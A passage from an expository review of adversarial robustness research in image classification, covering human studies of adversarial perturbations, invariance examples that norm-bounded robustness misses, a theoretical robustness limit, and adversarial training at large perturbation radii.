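| Cat, dog | 35 | 29 | 22 |
| Spider, snake | 24 | 19 | 16 |
| Broccoli, cabbage | 32 | 21 | 23 |

An overlapping team reanalysed these data in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023). The error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher with upright perturbations than with flipped ones (95% confidence interval), an effect of about two-thirds of a standard deviation (d = 0.66). The analysis seems to treat the 91 results in the table as independent, although they came from only 38 people, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

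The perturbation could have caused more errors by hiding something important, such as a cat's ears, without making people see the other class. Elsayed and colleagues therefore ran a condition in which both answers were wrong, using a slightly larger radius of 40/255. For example, they might perturb a picture of an airplane towards "dog" and let people answer only "cat" or "dog". For all three pairs of classes, people chose the target more than half the time. Poor image quality can't explain this, because it favours neither answer. The bias was clear only when people answered quickly.

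Hidden detail may still explain some of the errors in the main test. When Veerabadran and colleagues repeated the cat and dog test with 50 people and no time limit, the error rate was 13.5% with the perturbation and 8.9% in the control condition.

### Subtle biases without a time limit

Veerabadran and colleagues then looked for an effect at radii of 2/255 to 16/255. They showed participants two versions of the same photograph side by side for as long as they wanted and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. Both versions showed the same object, so participants could not choose between them based on the object itself. Each of the three experiments had about 390 participants.

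| The two versions | Choices in the predicted direction, above the 50% expected from guessing |
|---|---|
| A cat made more cat-like, and the same cat made less cat-like | 3 to 5 points |
| Another object perturbed towards "cat", and the same perturbation mirrored left to right | 5 to 7 points |
| Another object perturbed towards "cat", and the same object perturbed towards "truck" | 5 to 7 points |

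The ranges are 95% confidence intervals over all four radii and several classes. In the cat and truck experiment, the question alternated between "cat" and "truck" for the same kind of pair, and people's choices changed accordingly. A general preference for the sharper or less distorted picture would not produce that pattern. The question was odd, though, because both pictures might look nothing like a cat.

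At 2/255, people in this last experiment made the predicted choice 52% of the time, compared with 85.3% for a network that was not used to make the perturbations. If both people and the network guessed whenever the perturbation had no influence, the perturbation determined about 4% of the human choices and 71% of the network's. The effect on people was reliable but tiny (d was about 0.2 in all three experiments).

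These effects appeared when people compared pictures. When people classified single pictures, they made few errors, even with perturbations of 16/255. The perturbed omelet still looked like an omelet, but slightly more people judged it the more cat-like of two omelets.

In a direct comparison at 16/255, people tended to find that perturbations from transformers looked more like the target class than those from convolutional networks. The transformers' perturbations contained more edges, and people slightly preferred pictures whose perturbations had more edges (a correlation of 0.16).

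### Perturbations guided by robust networks

Gaziv and colleagues found much larger effects by making perturbations with robust networks, whose gradients tend to show features that people associate with a class. They used one ordinary ResNet-50 and three trained adversarially at L2 radii of 1, 3 and 10. Some perturbations were untargeted, and others targeted one of eight other classes. The search took up to 2,000 gradient steps.

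The 119 participants, recruited online, saw each picture for 200 milliseconds with no noise pattern afterwards. They then chose from nine buttons: dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect. The buttons changed places on every trial, and participants had no time limit.

Some wrong answers come from inattention, so Gaziv and colleagues estimated how often each person answered at random, using pictures of plain circles and triangles. If that happens on a share γ of trials and there are N buttons, the corrected probability of an answer is

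p = (p̂ − γ/N) / (1 − γ),

where p̂ is the observed share. With nine buttons and γ = 0.05, an observed 58% becomes 60%. The average γ was 4.9%, so the correction made little difference.

At a radius of 30, untargeted perturbations from the radius-3 network led people to choose a class other than the original about 90% of the time. People also misclassified 11.6% of unaltered photographs, so the perturbations did not cause all of these errors. Perturbations from the radius-1 and radius-10 networks were less effective, and those from the ordinary network had hardly any effect.

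At the same radius, people chose the target class 60% of the time when the radius-3 or radius-10 network guided a targeted perturbation. Random guessing would give 11%. People who recognize most of the photographs would pick a particular wrong class only about 1.5% of the time if their errors, 11.6% of answers, were spread evenly over the other eight choices.

Gaziv and colleagues also estimated the radius at which each method made people choose the target 10% of the time:

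| Source of the perturbation | L2 radius needed |
|---|---|
| Robust network, training radius 3 | 9 |
| Robust network, training radius 10 | 11 |
| Blend with a photograph of the target class | 47 |
| Robust network, training radius 1 | 196 |
| Ordinary network | not reached |

The figure of 196 must be an extrapolation, because the largest radius they list is 50. The ranking still shows that a little adversarial training was not enough and that training at 10 gave no advantage over training at 3.

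The blends and the ordinary network's perturbations also control for the effect of the limited list of answers. In 2019, Zhou and Firestone argued in *Humans can decipher adversarial images* that people can anticipate networks' labels for such images. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* replied that much of the agreement came from educated guesses, based on superficial features such as colour and the few answers on offer. With better controls, agreement fell almost to chance. In Gaziv and colleagues' experiment, people chose from the same nine buttons whatever the source of the perturbation, so the buttons alone cannot explain the 60%.

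L∞ perturbations looked about as convincing as the L2 ones but slightly less clean. Networks trained under L∞ were much less effective guides than those trained under L2.

### Longer viewing and other starting images

Elsayed and colleagues needed brief viewing to get their effect. The supplement to the published version of the robust-network study, *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*, reports tests at viewing times from 17 to 800 milliseconds, with untargeted perturbations of radius 20. The effect was just as strong at the longest times, and the shortest times increased it modestly or not at all, so it did not depend on brief viewing.

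The perturbations also worked on pictures from outside the original dataset. With the radius-3 network and a radius of 30, people chose the target this often:

| Starting image | Target chosen |
|---|---|
| Photographs from the original dataset | 60% |
| Pictures of the same nine classes from a different source | 51% |
| Arbitrary pictures from the internet and social media | 55% |
| Random noise | 70% |

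Noise has the highest score, but Gaziv and colleagues say that these pictures often failed to show some of the target classes convincingly. A likely reason for the high score is that noise contains no other animal, so somebody who sees a faint suggestion of a frog and must press one of nine buttons will probably press "frog". In a photograph of a dog, the perturbation also has to hide the dog.

A single perturbation could also combine two classes, such as frog and bird, so that some people reported seeing one and others reported the other. Combining three classes was much harder at a radius of 30.

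People still needed perturbations about twice as strong as a network did for the same rate of changed answers. Gaziv and colleagues measured this gap by showing the same pictures to a second network, which had the same design and training as the one that guided the perturbations but different random starting weights. This comparison is fairer than using the guiding network, since the perturbations were designed without direct access to either the second network or people's visual systems.

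### Is a radius of 30 small?

A radius of 30 looks small or large depending on the comparison. The table lists L2 lengths for ImageNet pictures.

| L2 length | What it corresponds to |
|---|---|
| 3 | Training radius of the most effective guide network |
| 6.1 | Longest perturbation in the usual L∞ ball of radius 4/255 |
| 19 | Replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple in one photograph |
| 30 | Largest radius that Gaziv and colleagues call low |
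| about 130 | Typical distance between two photographs |
| 388 | Distance from all black to all white |

An L2 norm of 30 is large for research on attacks. It is ten times the training radius and about five times the length of the longest perturbation in the 4/255 ball. Perturbations of this size are also easy to see. In pilot tests by McNeal and Ratan Murty, people could not detect perturbations of size 5, but in the two-second test by Laidlaw and colleagues, people picked out the original 82% of the time at an L2 norm of 9.4.

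Gaziv and colleagues call a perturbation of this length small because it is less than a quarter of the typical distance between photographs, and because random noise of the same length hardly affects people's answers. People's error rate was 13.4% with such noise and 11.6% with clean pictures, a difference well within the margin of error.

However, the test with noise is weak evidence about the most effective perturbations, because noise has only a small component in any particular direction. For noise of length 30, that component is typically about 0.08, whereas perturbations in directions chosen using the radius-3 network had to reach length 9 before people chose the target 10% of the time.

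The goldfinch and pineapple examples had already shown that a ball of radius 30 around a photograph can contain a picture of something else. Gaziv and colleagues add an automatic way to find such pictures from most starting photographs, often for a class chosen in advance.

People are probably not making a mistake when they label these pictures. Gaziv and colleagues count an answer as wrong if it differs from the class of the original photograph, but if a perturbation has turned a dog into a convincing cat, "cat" is the reasonable answer. Elsayed and colleagues mostly avoided this problem by keeping their perturbations small enough that people with unlimited time could still see the original class. At a radius of 30, the result is that the perturbation changes the label people give.

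### Making the right answer easier

The same method can also strengthen the class a photograph already shows. *L-WISE* (Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues, 2024), which shares two authors with the earlier study, perturbed photographs of 16 kinds of animal to raise a robust network's score for the correct class. The 62 participants saw each picture for 17 milliseconds. Their accuracy rose from 75% on the original photographs to 84% at an L2 radius of 20.

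Three standard ways of improving contrast or lighting had no significant effect, even though they changed the pictures more on average, with L2 norms of 26 to 106. The gain therefore depended on which features the perturbation strengthened.

Smaller perturbations helped people learn unfamiliar classes. Beginners learned to distinguish four species of moth using pictures whose perturbations started at a radius of 8 and shrank during training. They then classified 58% of new, unaltered photographs correctly, compared with 47% for people who trained on ordinary pictures. For four kinds of skin lesion, the scores were 45% and 38%. In one example, the perturbation enlarged the spots on a moth's wings, which may have shown learners what to look for.

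Such pictures may leave out real variety. At large radii, harmless moles all tended to become smooth, uniform blobs, which are easy to distinguish from melanoma but unlike many real moles.

### Images that make networks disagree

These experiments all start with what a network responds to and ask whether people respond too. One can also look for images on which networks disagree, and ask which network people side with. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, introduced this method. To find an image that network A classifies as a 7 and network B as a 3, they maximized

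min( p_A(7), 1 − p_A(3), p_B(3), 1 − p_B(7) ),

where p_A(7) is the probability that network A gives to a 7 being present. The score is high only if each network is confident in its own digit and rejects the other's. At least one network must then be wrong, whatever the image shows. An ordinary attack has to assume that the image keeps its class, usually because the perturbation is small. Here no such assumption is necessary, so the search does not have to stay inside a norm ball.

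Golan and colleagues started from random noise and made images that two networks classified differently. When both networks were ordinary, people saw no digit or object in the images. Images made with an L2-trained digit network contained traces of digits, which people tended to read as that network did. On CIFAR-10, the two adversarially trained networks predicted people's judgements better than the ordinary ones did, but less well than a network that had also learned how likely each image was. No network predicted a person's judgements as well as the average of other people's judgements did.

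In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) applied the method to four of the most robust ImageNet networks, all trained under L∞ at 4/255. When Golan and colleagues had set robust networks against each other, the images were often unrecognizable, which makes it hard to tell which network people agree with. Reznik and colleagues therefore searched the inputs of BigGAN, an image generator, so that every image would contain something like an object.

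The researchers used eight classes, including lion, golden retriever, container ship and garbage truck. For each pair of networks and each pairing of classes, they kept the three images on which the networks disagreed most, for a total of 1,008. Ten of the sixty participants judged each image. Participants had unlimited time to choose between the two classes the networks had given, and they rated their confidence.

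| Predictor | Agreement with individual answers |
|---|---|
| The networks that the image was made to divide | 48.6% to 51.3% |
| The same four networks, on images made with other pairs | 64.6% to 72.0% |
| 17 other robust networks | 60.7% to 73.2% |
| The majority of the other nine people | 85.0% to 86.8% |

Even when all ten people gave the same answer, the targeted networks matched that answer only 45.3% to 54.5% of the time, so vague images don't explain the first row.

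But the experiment's design partly determined that row. The two networks behind each image always gave opposite answers, so every human answer matched exactly one of them. The four networks' scores therefore had to average 50%, however well the networks matched people on other images. One network could still have scored well above 50%. In a simulation by Reznik and colleagues, a network whose predictions determined the human answers scored 85.5% to 87.9%. None of the real networks came close to that, so none was consistently nearer to human judgement than the others.

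The second and third rows give a fairer comparison with people, because nobody designed the images to fool the 17 other networks or any particular person. Those networks agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Networks with higher robust accuracy did not agree with participants noticeably more often.

### How both results can hold

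Gaziv and colleagues found that robust networks can be used to guide people's answers, but Reznik and colleagues found that such networks often give different answers from people. A perturbation transfers if the network and the viewer rely on some of the same features, even if they don't share all of them.

In a simple model, every observer decides between "lion" and "truck" by adding up evidence, and a positive total means "lion". Some of the evidence, s, is common to all observers. The rest is specific to each: a for network A, b for network B, c for a third network and h for people. An attack that pushes network A towards "lion" raises s + a. Part of the increase usually comes from s, so people's total, s + h, rises too.

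A search for disagreement makes s + a positive and s + b negative. It can do this by raising a and lowering b, with no reason to push s either way. Here are two possible results:

| | Network A | Network B | Third network | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1, s = 0.5 | 0.5 + 2 = 2.5 | 0.5 − 3 = −2.5 | 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7 | 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 |
| Image 2, s = −0.5 | −0.5 + 3 = 2.5 | −0.5 − 2 = −2.5 | −0.5 + 0.2 = −0.3 | −0.5 − 1 = −1.5 |

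People call the first image a lion and the second a truck. Networks A and B are each right once, while the third network agrees with people both times because the search did not change s. Real observers are far more complicated, but the experiment by Reznik and colleagues shows the same pattern. The targeted networks performed at chance, the other networks did better, and people agreed strongly with one another.

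The two studies also searched different sets of images. Gaziv and colleagues stayed within an L2 distance of 30 from a starting image, usually a photograph, whereas BigGAN's images need not be close to any photograph. Reznik and colleagues point out that adversarial training does not directly constrain the boundaries between classes outside the norm balls around the training images.

The network that worked best for guiding changes to people's answers was L2-trained at a radius of 3, and L∞-trained networks did much worse. Reznik and colleagues tested only L∞-trained networks, so it is still unknown whether L2-trained ones would agree with people more often on images of this kind.

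## When the norm ball contains another class

Gaziv and colleagues could often alter a photograph of one animal, within an L2 distance of 30, so that people saw a different animal. A network that gave the same label to every image within that distance of the original would count as perfectly robust there, but it would wrongly give the altered photograph the original label.

How soon this problem arises depends on the image's label-change radius, which Tramèr and colleagues define as

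ε*(x) = the smallest ‖δ‖ for which people give x + δ a different label.

The new label has to be a definite class, so a digit smudged until nobody can read it doesn't count. The smallest radius at which the ball contains another class depends on the norm and the image. For the goldfinch photograph that was changed into a pineapple, that radius is at most 19 under L2.

An invariance example is a perturbed image that people label differently from the original but the network does not, the reverse of the usual adversarial example. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) introduced the idea without limiting the size of the perturbation. Tramèr and colleagues added a limit because finding an invariance example can otherwise be trivial. Given an 8, an attacker could simply find an unaltered 3 that the network mistakes for an 8 and call the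 difference between the two images a perturbation.

### Too little robustness or too much

As the goldfinch showed, the same L2 radius can be too small for one change and too large for another. Tramèr and colleagues put the argument in general form:

1. For some image x, the norm is misaligned with human labels. A picture x₂ of another class lies at distance ε*(x), while a picture x₁ that lies further away still shows the original class.
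2. If training makes the network keep its answer only within a radius below ε*(x), x₁ is outside the ball. Nothing in the training goal stops the network from misclassifying it.
3. If the radius is ε*(x) or more, x₂ is inside the ball. A network that is robust there must give x₂ the label of x, so x₂ is an invariance example.

The failure in step 3 is certain, but the one in step 2 is only possible. A perfect classifier would label both pictures correctly but would not be robust beyond ε*(x). The argument therefore proves that robustness within a norm ball is not enough as a goal, and that it is the wrong goal when the ball is too large. It doesn't prove that every network must trade one failure for the other.

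*Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, 2025) describes the same gap as one between stability and correctness. Robust accuracy compares the network's prediction on x + δ with the label of x, even if adding δ has changed the correct label.

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) made an earlier form of the argument in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*. Their extreme case is a classifier that labels every image "7". No perturbation can change its label, but every image of another digit near a 7 is an invariance example.

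They also studied a nearly perfect classifier that told points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a sphere of radius 1.3 in 500 dimensions, but measured a point's length from only 490 of the coordinates. An ordinary attack can move a point around the outer sphere, shifting its length into the ten ignored coordinates, until the classifier places it on the inner one. An invariance attack can move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the classifier's answer, by changing only the ignored coordinates. Ordinary attacks found no failures starting from the inner sphere, and invariance attacks found none starting from the outer one.

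### Uniform grey at 0.5

Under L∞, the range of pixel values limits the radius at which a network can be robust. Every pixel value lies between 0 and 1, so it is within 0.5 of mid-grey, and a perturbation of radius 0.5 can turn any image into the same uniform grey. A network assigns that grey image only one class, so it cannot be robust at this radius around both a 3 and a 7. Its robust accuracy cannot exceed the share of the most common class, which is about 11% on MNIST.

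Uniform grey belongs to no class, so it is not an invariance example. At a radius slightly above 0.5, however, the ball contains a faint version of every possible picture. At 0.55, it includes every image whose pixel values all lie between 0.45 and 0.55, so it contains any digit at a tenth of full contrast.

### Digits that people relabelled

Tramèr and colleagues made invariance examples from MNIST digits to find out whether smaller norm balls already contain other classes. They chose MNIST because it was the only image dataset on which networks could resist fairly large perturbations.

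For L0, the method had four steps:

1. It rotated, shifted, slanted and resized the training digits of all other classes, and picked the result that differed from the original in the fewest pixels.
2. It marked the pixels where the two digits differed by more than 0.5 and grouped them into regions.
3. It copied every possible combination of these regions into the original, because some of the differences were superfluous. Turning an 8 into a 3, for example, mainly requires opening the loops on the left.
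4. It used an image generator trained on digits to select the most plausible candidate.

The last two steps halved the number of changed pixels. The successful images differed from the originals in 26 of 784 pixels on average. The L∞ experiments used the automated blends and hand edits described earlier, at radii of 0.3 and 0.4.

Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of them unaltered. An image counted as a success if at least 70% of its raters gave it the same new label. All the raters agreed on 98 of the 100 unaltered digits, and over 90% agreed on the other two.

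| Perturbation | Images with a new human label |
|---|---|
| L0, automated | 55% |
| L∞ 0.3, automated | 21% |
| L∞ 0.3, handmade | 26% |
| L∞ 0.4, automated | 37% |
| L∞ 0.4, handmade | 88% |

Even at 0.3, the customary radius for MNIST, the labels of at least a fifth of the digits can be changed. The steep rise for handmade images probably comes from the contrast between old and new strokes. At 0.3, old strokes keep at least 70% of their brightness and new ones reach at most 30%, a much wider gap than at 0.4.

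No network was used to make these images, so the same set could test every network. The next table shows how often each network agreed with people on the images whose human label had changed.

| Network | L0 | L∞ 0.3 | L∞ 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| Adversarially trained, L∞ 0.3 | 56% | 0% | 16% |
| Adversarially trained, L2 2 | 27% | 5% | 19% |
| Binary-ABS | 47% | 0% | 8% |

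The 0.3 images were harder for the networks than the 0.4 ones because a smaller perturbation is less likely to change a network's answer, even when it has changed people's answers.

Binary-ABS rounds each pixel to black or white before classifying the digit, which can remove both adversarial perturbations and visible parts of the image. If an attacker raises a black pixel to 0.4, the network rounds it back to 0. It also erases a whole stroke drawn at 0.4, though people can see it clearly. The 2019 work by Jacobsen and colleagues includes a 1 and a 4 that become identical after rounding.

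The ordinary network's lead is less certain than it looks in the table. Only about 21 images at radius 0.3 had a new human label, so 33% is about seven images. In the 2019 work, a different ordinary network agreed with people on 54% of the L0 images and none of the L∞ ones, and several robust networks did at least as well. A fair comparison would use networks that differ only in their training.

### Vulnerability rises with the training radius

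Tramèr and colleagues made that comparison by training one network design at L∞ radii from 0 to 0.4. Networks trained at larger radii agreed with people less often on the L∞ invariance examples. Even those trained at radii below 0.1 agreed less often than the ordinary network. Networks trained under L1, at radii up to 15, showed the same trend on the L0 images.

Training makes a network robust only up to about the training radius, but it can make the network excessively invariant at larger radii. A network trained at 0.3 classified 92% of digits correctly under attacks of radius 0.3, but only 7% at 0.4. A network trained at 0.2 was more vulnerable than an ordinary one to invariance examples of radius 0.3 and above. Training at a radius safely below the label-change radius may therefore still do some harm.

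Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, found a similar decline with their own network. On 100 handmade images from the earlier study, the network agreed with people 80.0% of the time after ordinary training and 57.9% after adversarial training.

### A correct certificate

A failed attack doesn't prove that no adversarial perturbation exists, but for some networks a mathematical proof rules out every one in the ball. Tramèr and colleagues tested an MNIST network whose designers had proved that it was at least 87% accurate under L∞ perturbations of radius 0.4. The network kept the original digit's label on 96% of the 100 automated images at that radius. Its label matched people's on 63% of those images and on only 12% of the handmade ones.

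The proof contains no mistake. It establishes that, for 87% of the test digits x with recorded label y,

the network answers y for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ 0.4.

This statement does not include the label that people give x′. It guarantees 87% accuracy only if y is the right answer for every x′ in the ball, and at 0.4 this is often false. The test results are what one would expect from a network that always repeats the original label. People changed their label for 37% of the automated images, so such a network would be right on the other 63%. People changed their label for 88% of the handmade images, so it would be right on 12% of those.

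A certificate does not show whether a norm ball contains images of another class. If the designers had proved 100% robustness instead of 87%, the network would have misclassified every image in the balls that had become another digit.

### Features that are too robust

These networks overlook changes of class but still do well on ordinary test digits, partly because MNIST is unusually tidy. Its digits are centred, upright and nearly black and white, so two digits of different classes almost always differ by close to 1 at some pixel. Balls of radius 0.4 around them therefore do not overlap, and a network can give each ball a single label without contradicting any training example. The training and test sets both lack the ambiguous grey digits that would expose the problem.

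This explains how a network can fit its training data. For it to succeed on new digits too, the data must contain what Tramèr and colleagues call overly robust features. These predict the class in the dataset and survive large perturbations, but people don't use them to decide what an image shows. One example is the number of pixels brighter than 0.5. In MNIST, a high count helps to identify an 8, which uses a lot of ink, though people also recognize an 8 drawn with thin strokes. A perturbation of 0.4 can hardly change the count because few pixels start near the middle of the range.

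Their mathematical model makes this exact. Each example has a true class z, which is +1 or −1, and three kinds of features:

- **x₁** equals z/2. People's label is the sign of x₁, so a change just over 0.5 can reverse it.
- **x₂** equals z or −z. In the world at large, it matches z barely more than half the time.
- **The remaining d features** are noise, each shifted very slightly towards z.

Collecting and cleaning a dataset removes unusual examples, which in the model makes x₂ match z much more often, say 95% of the time. A classifier that uses only x₂ is then 95% accurate on the dataset. It stays 95% accurate under every perturbation up to 0.99, because reversing x₂ takes a change of 1. But perturbations of that size can always reverse x₁, which also reverses the human label, so in the worst case the classifier agrees with people 0% of the time.

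The best classifier under ordinary training has the opposite weakness. It relies partly on the many noisy features, as in the model of Tsipras and colleagues, so tiny changes to all of them can reverse its answer. This section's model shows that the same dataset can lead to both failures, but not how common overly robust features are in photographs.

### Partial remedies

If people know that a feature is irrelevant, they can vary it at random during training so that the network stops relying on it. In the model, randomizing everything except x₁ leaves only the feature that people use.

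For MNIST, Tramèr and colleagues rotated and shifted each digit slightly before perturbing it. This made robust accuracy at large radii harder to achieve, as expected if many of the perturbed digits should have a new label. Networks trained this way agreed with people more often on the invariance examples, but those trained at large radii still did worse than an ordinary network.

Rauter and colleagues instead added invariance examples to the training data. They generated 500 with the automated method, and ten people labelled them. The labels mattered a great deal. When an ordinary network trained further on 500 examples with the algorithm's labels, its accuracy on unaltered digits collapsed to 7.9%. With the human labels, the results were as follows:

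| Training | Unaltered digits | L∞ attack at 0.3 | Invariance examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 0% | 80.0% |
| Adversarial | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Adversarial, then invariance examples | 99.0% | 52.1% | 67.0% |
| Both kinds together | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

Training on both kinds of example together worked better than training on one kind and then the other, because the later training partly undid the earlier. Compared with adversarial training alone, the mixture lowered robustness by about 10 points and raised agreement with people by 13 points. Each of the last two columns is based on 100 images, so the exact tradeoff is uncertain. The method also needs people to label the new images, which would be expensive for a large dataset.

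### A limit for every classifier

The problems described so far arise with particular networks and radii. In *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, Dai and Gifford (2021) proved a limit that holds for any classifier.

Their theorem concerns images of n by n pixels with h colour values each, and any class that contains no more than half of all possible images. At most one class can be bigger than that. For every c above 0, fewer than a fraction 2e^(−2c²) of the images in the class keep their label under all changes to

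2 + c·√h·n

values. For ImageNet-sized images, n is 224 and h is 3. Setting c to 1.63 makes the fraction 1% and the number of values about 630. In other words, at least 99% of the images in the class are within 630 changed values of leaving it, out of 150,528. A second bound implies that an L2 perturbation of about 6.3 is also enough for 99% of them, if each value has 8 bits. For L∞ the bound approaches 1, the largest change possible, so it rules out nothing.

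The proof treats images as points and links any two that differ in a single value, so the fewest links connecting two images is their L0 distance. Any set of at most half the points has a large border, so adding every point within a number of steps proportional to n enlarges the set by a known factor. If a sizeable part of a class were further than this from the class's border, enlarging that part by the same number of steps would keep it inside the class but also make it larger than the class, which is a contradiction.

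A crude classifier shows where the scale comes from. It labels an image "bright" if the values add up to more than half the maximum, and "dark" otherwise. In a random ImageNet-sized image, the total is about 75,000 and typically differs from the halfway point by √(150,528/12), or 112. Changes that add up to 112 are therefore often enough to switch the label. Dai and Gifford prove that, under L0 and L1, no classifier can improve on this one by more than a constant factor.

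The theorem also applies to people. Dai and Gifford imagine a person in a room who labels each picture shown on a monitor or leaves it unlabelled. If a picture appears again, a computer repeats the person's earlier answer. Together, the person and computer form a classifier. If the person leaves static unlabelled, less than half of all images are labelled, so most labelled images must be a small change away from being unlabelled.

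They suggest that line drawings illustrate this sensitivity. A white outline on black, 200 pixels long and one pixel wide, can depict a parachute while changing only 600 values, three per pixel. But the change has an L2 norm of 24.5, well above the bound of 6.3, so line drawings don't explain the L2 result.

### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem gives every possible image equal weight, and photographs are a tiny fraction of them. Salvatore and colleagues estimated that the photographs of one ImageNet class vary in only about 20 dimensions out of 150,528. All of these photographs could be among the 1% of images that the theorem doesn't cover.

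A rough count suggests what the other 99% look like. If every value in one photograph of a dog can move by at most one step of 1/255 in either direction, there are 3^150,528 possible images, or about 10^71,800. With up to eight steps in either direction, there are about 10^185,200, and the dog is still easy to see. Noisier versions outnumber cleaner ones so heavily that in almost every image people would call a dog, the dog must be barely recognizable, so it is not surprising that a small change can make it disappear.

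Changing what people see in a photograph seems to take a larger perturbation. Even the most effective perturbations in Gaziv and colleagues' experiment had to reach an L2 length of 9 before people chose the target class 10% of the time. The experiment doesn't rule out more effective perturbations, but the theorem doesn't imply that they exist. The theorem guarantees only that an image can leave its class, perhaps by becoming meaningless static, so it puts no limit on the label-change radius. For the same reasons, it doesn't prevent a network from being robust on every photograph people take.

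### Invariance examples in photographs

In 2018, Jacobsen and colleagues produced invariance examples for ImageNet with no limit on the size of the change. They built a network that can run backwards. It outputs 1,000 class scores and many other numbers that play no part in the classification. They combined the scores from one photograph with the other numbers from a second, then ran the network in reverse. The resulting image looked like the second photograph, but the network gave it exactly the same 1,000 probabilities as the first.

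The network's error rate was 29.5%, close to the 28.7% of VGG-19, and a gradient search found similar images for a standard ResNet-152. None of these networks was adversarially trained, so adversarial training cannot be the only cause of excessive invariance. Jacobsen and colleagues attribute it to the cross-entropy loss, which rewards a network for finding enough evidence to name the class but not for using all the available evidence.

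Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, found a way to reach such images gradually. They start from a source photograph, such as a goose, and move towards a target photograph, such as a terrier. They remove the part of each step that lies along the network's gradient because, to a first approximation, only that part would change the network's confidence in "goose". They also add a small correction that raises the confidence again. The search ends at an image that looks like the terrier but that the network still classifies as a goose.

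They did this for about 1,000 ImageNet photographs with five targets each. For an ordinary ResNet-50, the final images differed from the targets by a root-mean-square of 0.008 per value, or about 3 in L2 length. Compared with the terrier photograph, such an image is a standard adversarial example, because a small perturbation has made the network answer "goose". Jacobsen and colleagues had already pointed out that, without a size limit, the two kinds of failure can be the same image described from different starting points. Tramèr and colleagues' argument is about images inside the ball around the goose, and these images are far outside it.

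For a ResNet-50 adversarially trained at L∞ 4/255, the final images were further from the targets (0.029 per value, or about 11 in L2 length). Balasubramanian and colleagues nevertheless conclude that adversarial training made this network more invariant overall. They blended each source photograph with two of its final images in varying proportions and measured the network's confidence in the source class, which averaged 0.83 for the robust network and 0.56 for the ordinary one. For a transformer, the robust version averaged 0.59 and the ordinary version 0.68. High confidence in the source class is not always a mistake, because many of the blends are double exposures with no single correct label. The study did not have people label them.

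There is less evidence from photographs for changes within the norm ball. Tramèr and colleagues expect the same conflict wherever a small object determines the class, as with the goldfinch. They think it has not appeared on ImageNet because no network is yet robust at such radii. In *Generating Invariance-Based Adversarial Examples*, Merkle, Sirbu and colleagues (2024) recorded where 25 people looked in pictures and used this to choose which parts to cover or replace with a patch from another picture. They concluded that invariance examples can be made for complex images, but only with care.

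Muthukumar and colleagues propose replacing the norm with a measure that takes direction into account. In their example, noise, motion blur and stronger colours each change a photograph of a rose hip by an L∞ norm of 240/255, and it still shows a rose hip. A change of equal norm towards a picture of another class does not. For each direction u that eventually leads from x to another class, they calculate

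(length of δ along u) / (distance from x to the edge of its class along u)

and take the largest result. If x + δ already shows another class, then δ itself points in such a direction and reaches at least as far as the edge, so the measure is 1 or more. A limit below 1 therefore excludes every change of class, whatever its norm.

Computing this exactly would require people's labels for all possible images. Muthukumar and colleagues approximate it with the directions from x towards training images of other classes. In their tests on ImageNet, the approximation separated harmless changes from changes of class about as well as DreamSim did. The approximation may work less well when only a small object changes. Replacing the goldfinch with a pineapple leaves the background untouched, so the change has only a small component in the direction of any whole photograph of a pineapple.

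## Training and testing with large radii

On MNIST, even the usual norm ball around an image can contain digits of another class, and adversarial training teaches the network to mislabel them. In *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022) looked for the same problem on CIFAR-10 at larger L∞ radii.

They judged from examples that people would still give every image its original label after a perturbation of 8/255. At 16/255, some images look unchanged and others look partly like another class. For example, one perturbation gives a frog some features of a deer, but the training label is still "frog". At 32/255, the label people would give changes in many cases, so they saw no practical value in robustness at that radius and aimed for 16/255.

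The problem tends to grow as training proceeds, because the perturbations begin to depict other classes only as the network becomes robust.

### Doubling the training radius

Addepalli and colleagues trained a small network, ResNet-18, at radii of 8/255 and 16/255 with several existing methods. These include TRADES, which trains the network to give similar answers to an image and its perturbed version, and AWP (adversarial weight perturbation), which also perturbs the network's weights during training. They tested the networks with AutoAttack at 8/255 and a strong gradient attack at 16/255.

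| Method | Training radius | Unaltered | Attack at 8/255 | Attack at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 8/255 | 81.1% | 48.6% | 15.8% |
| | 16/255 | 64.9% | 46.2% | 26.7% |
| TRADES | 8/255 | 80.5% | 49.4% | 19.3% |
| | 16/255 | 75.3% | 35.1% | 10.1% |
| AWP | 8/255 | 80.5% | 49.9% | 19.7% |
| | 16/255 | 71.6% | 40.6% | 15.9% |

Every method lost accuracy on unaltered images at the larger radius. Addepalli and colleagues attribute this to the conflict over labels, but that can't be the only cause. The test at 16/255 counts the original label as correct even if the picture has changed, so a network that had learned what it was trained to do should do well on it. The TRADES and AWP networks trained at the larger radius did worse on this test than the ones trained at 8/255, so they had not learned what they were trained to do.

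Shaeiri and co-authors had earlier found that the loss stops improving very early when training starts at a large radius. To fix this, they trained at 8/255 first and then at 16/255 for only five more passes through the data. In tests by Addepalli and colleagues, this raised standard adversarial training's accuracy on unaltered images from 64.9% to 72.0%, without changing the labels.

### Two kinds of perturbation, two targets

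Addepalli and colleagues propose Oracle-Aligned Adversarial Training, which treats perturbations differently depending on whether they are likely to change the label that a human observer (the "oracle") would give. Asking people to label every perturbed image during training would be far too slow, so the method uses two attacks, each designed to produce one kind of perturbation.

1. For the first quarter of training, the radius is 4/255. It then grows steadily and reaches 16/255 at the end.
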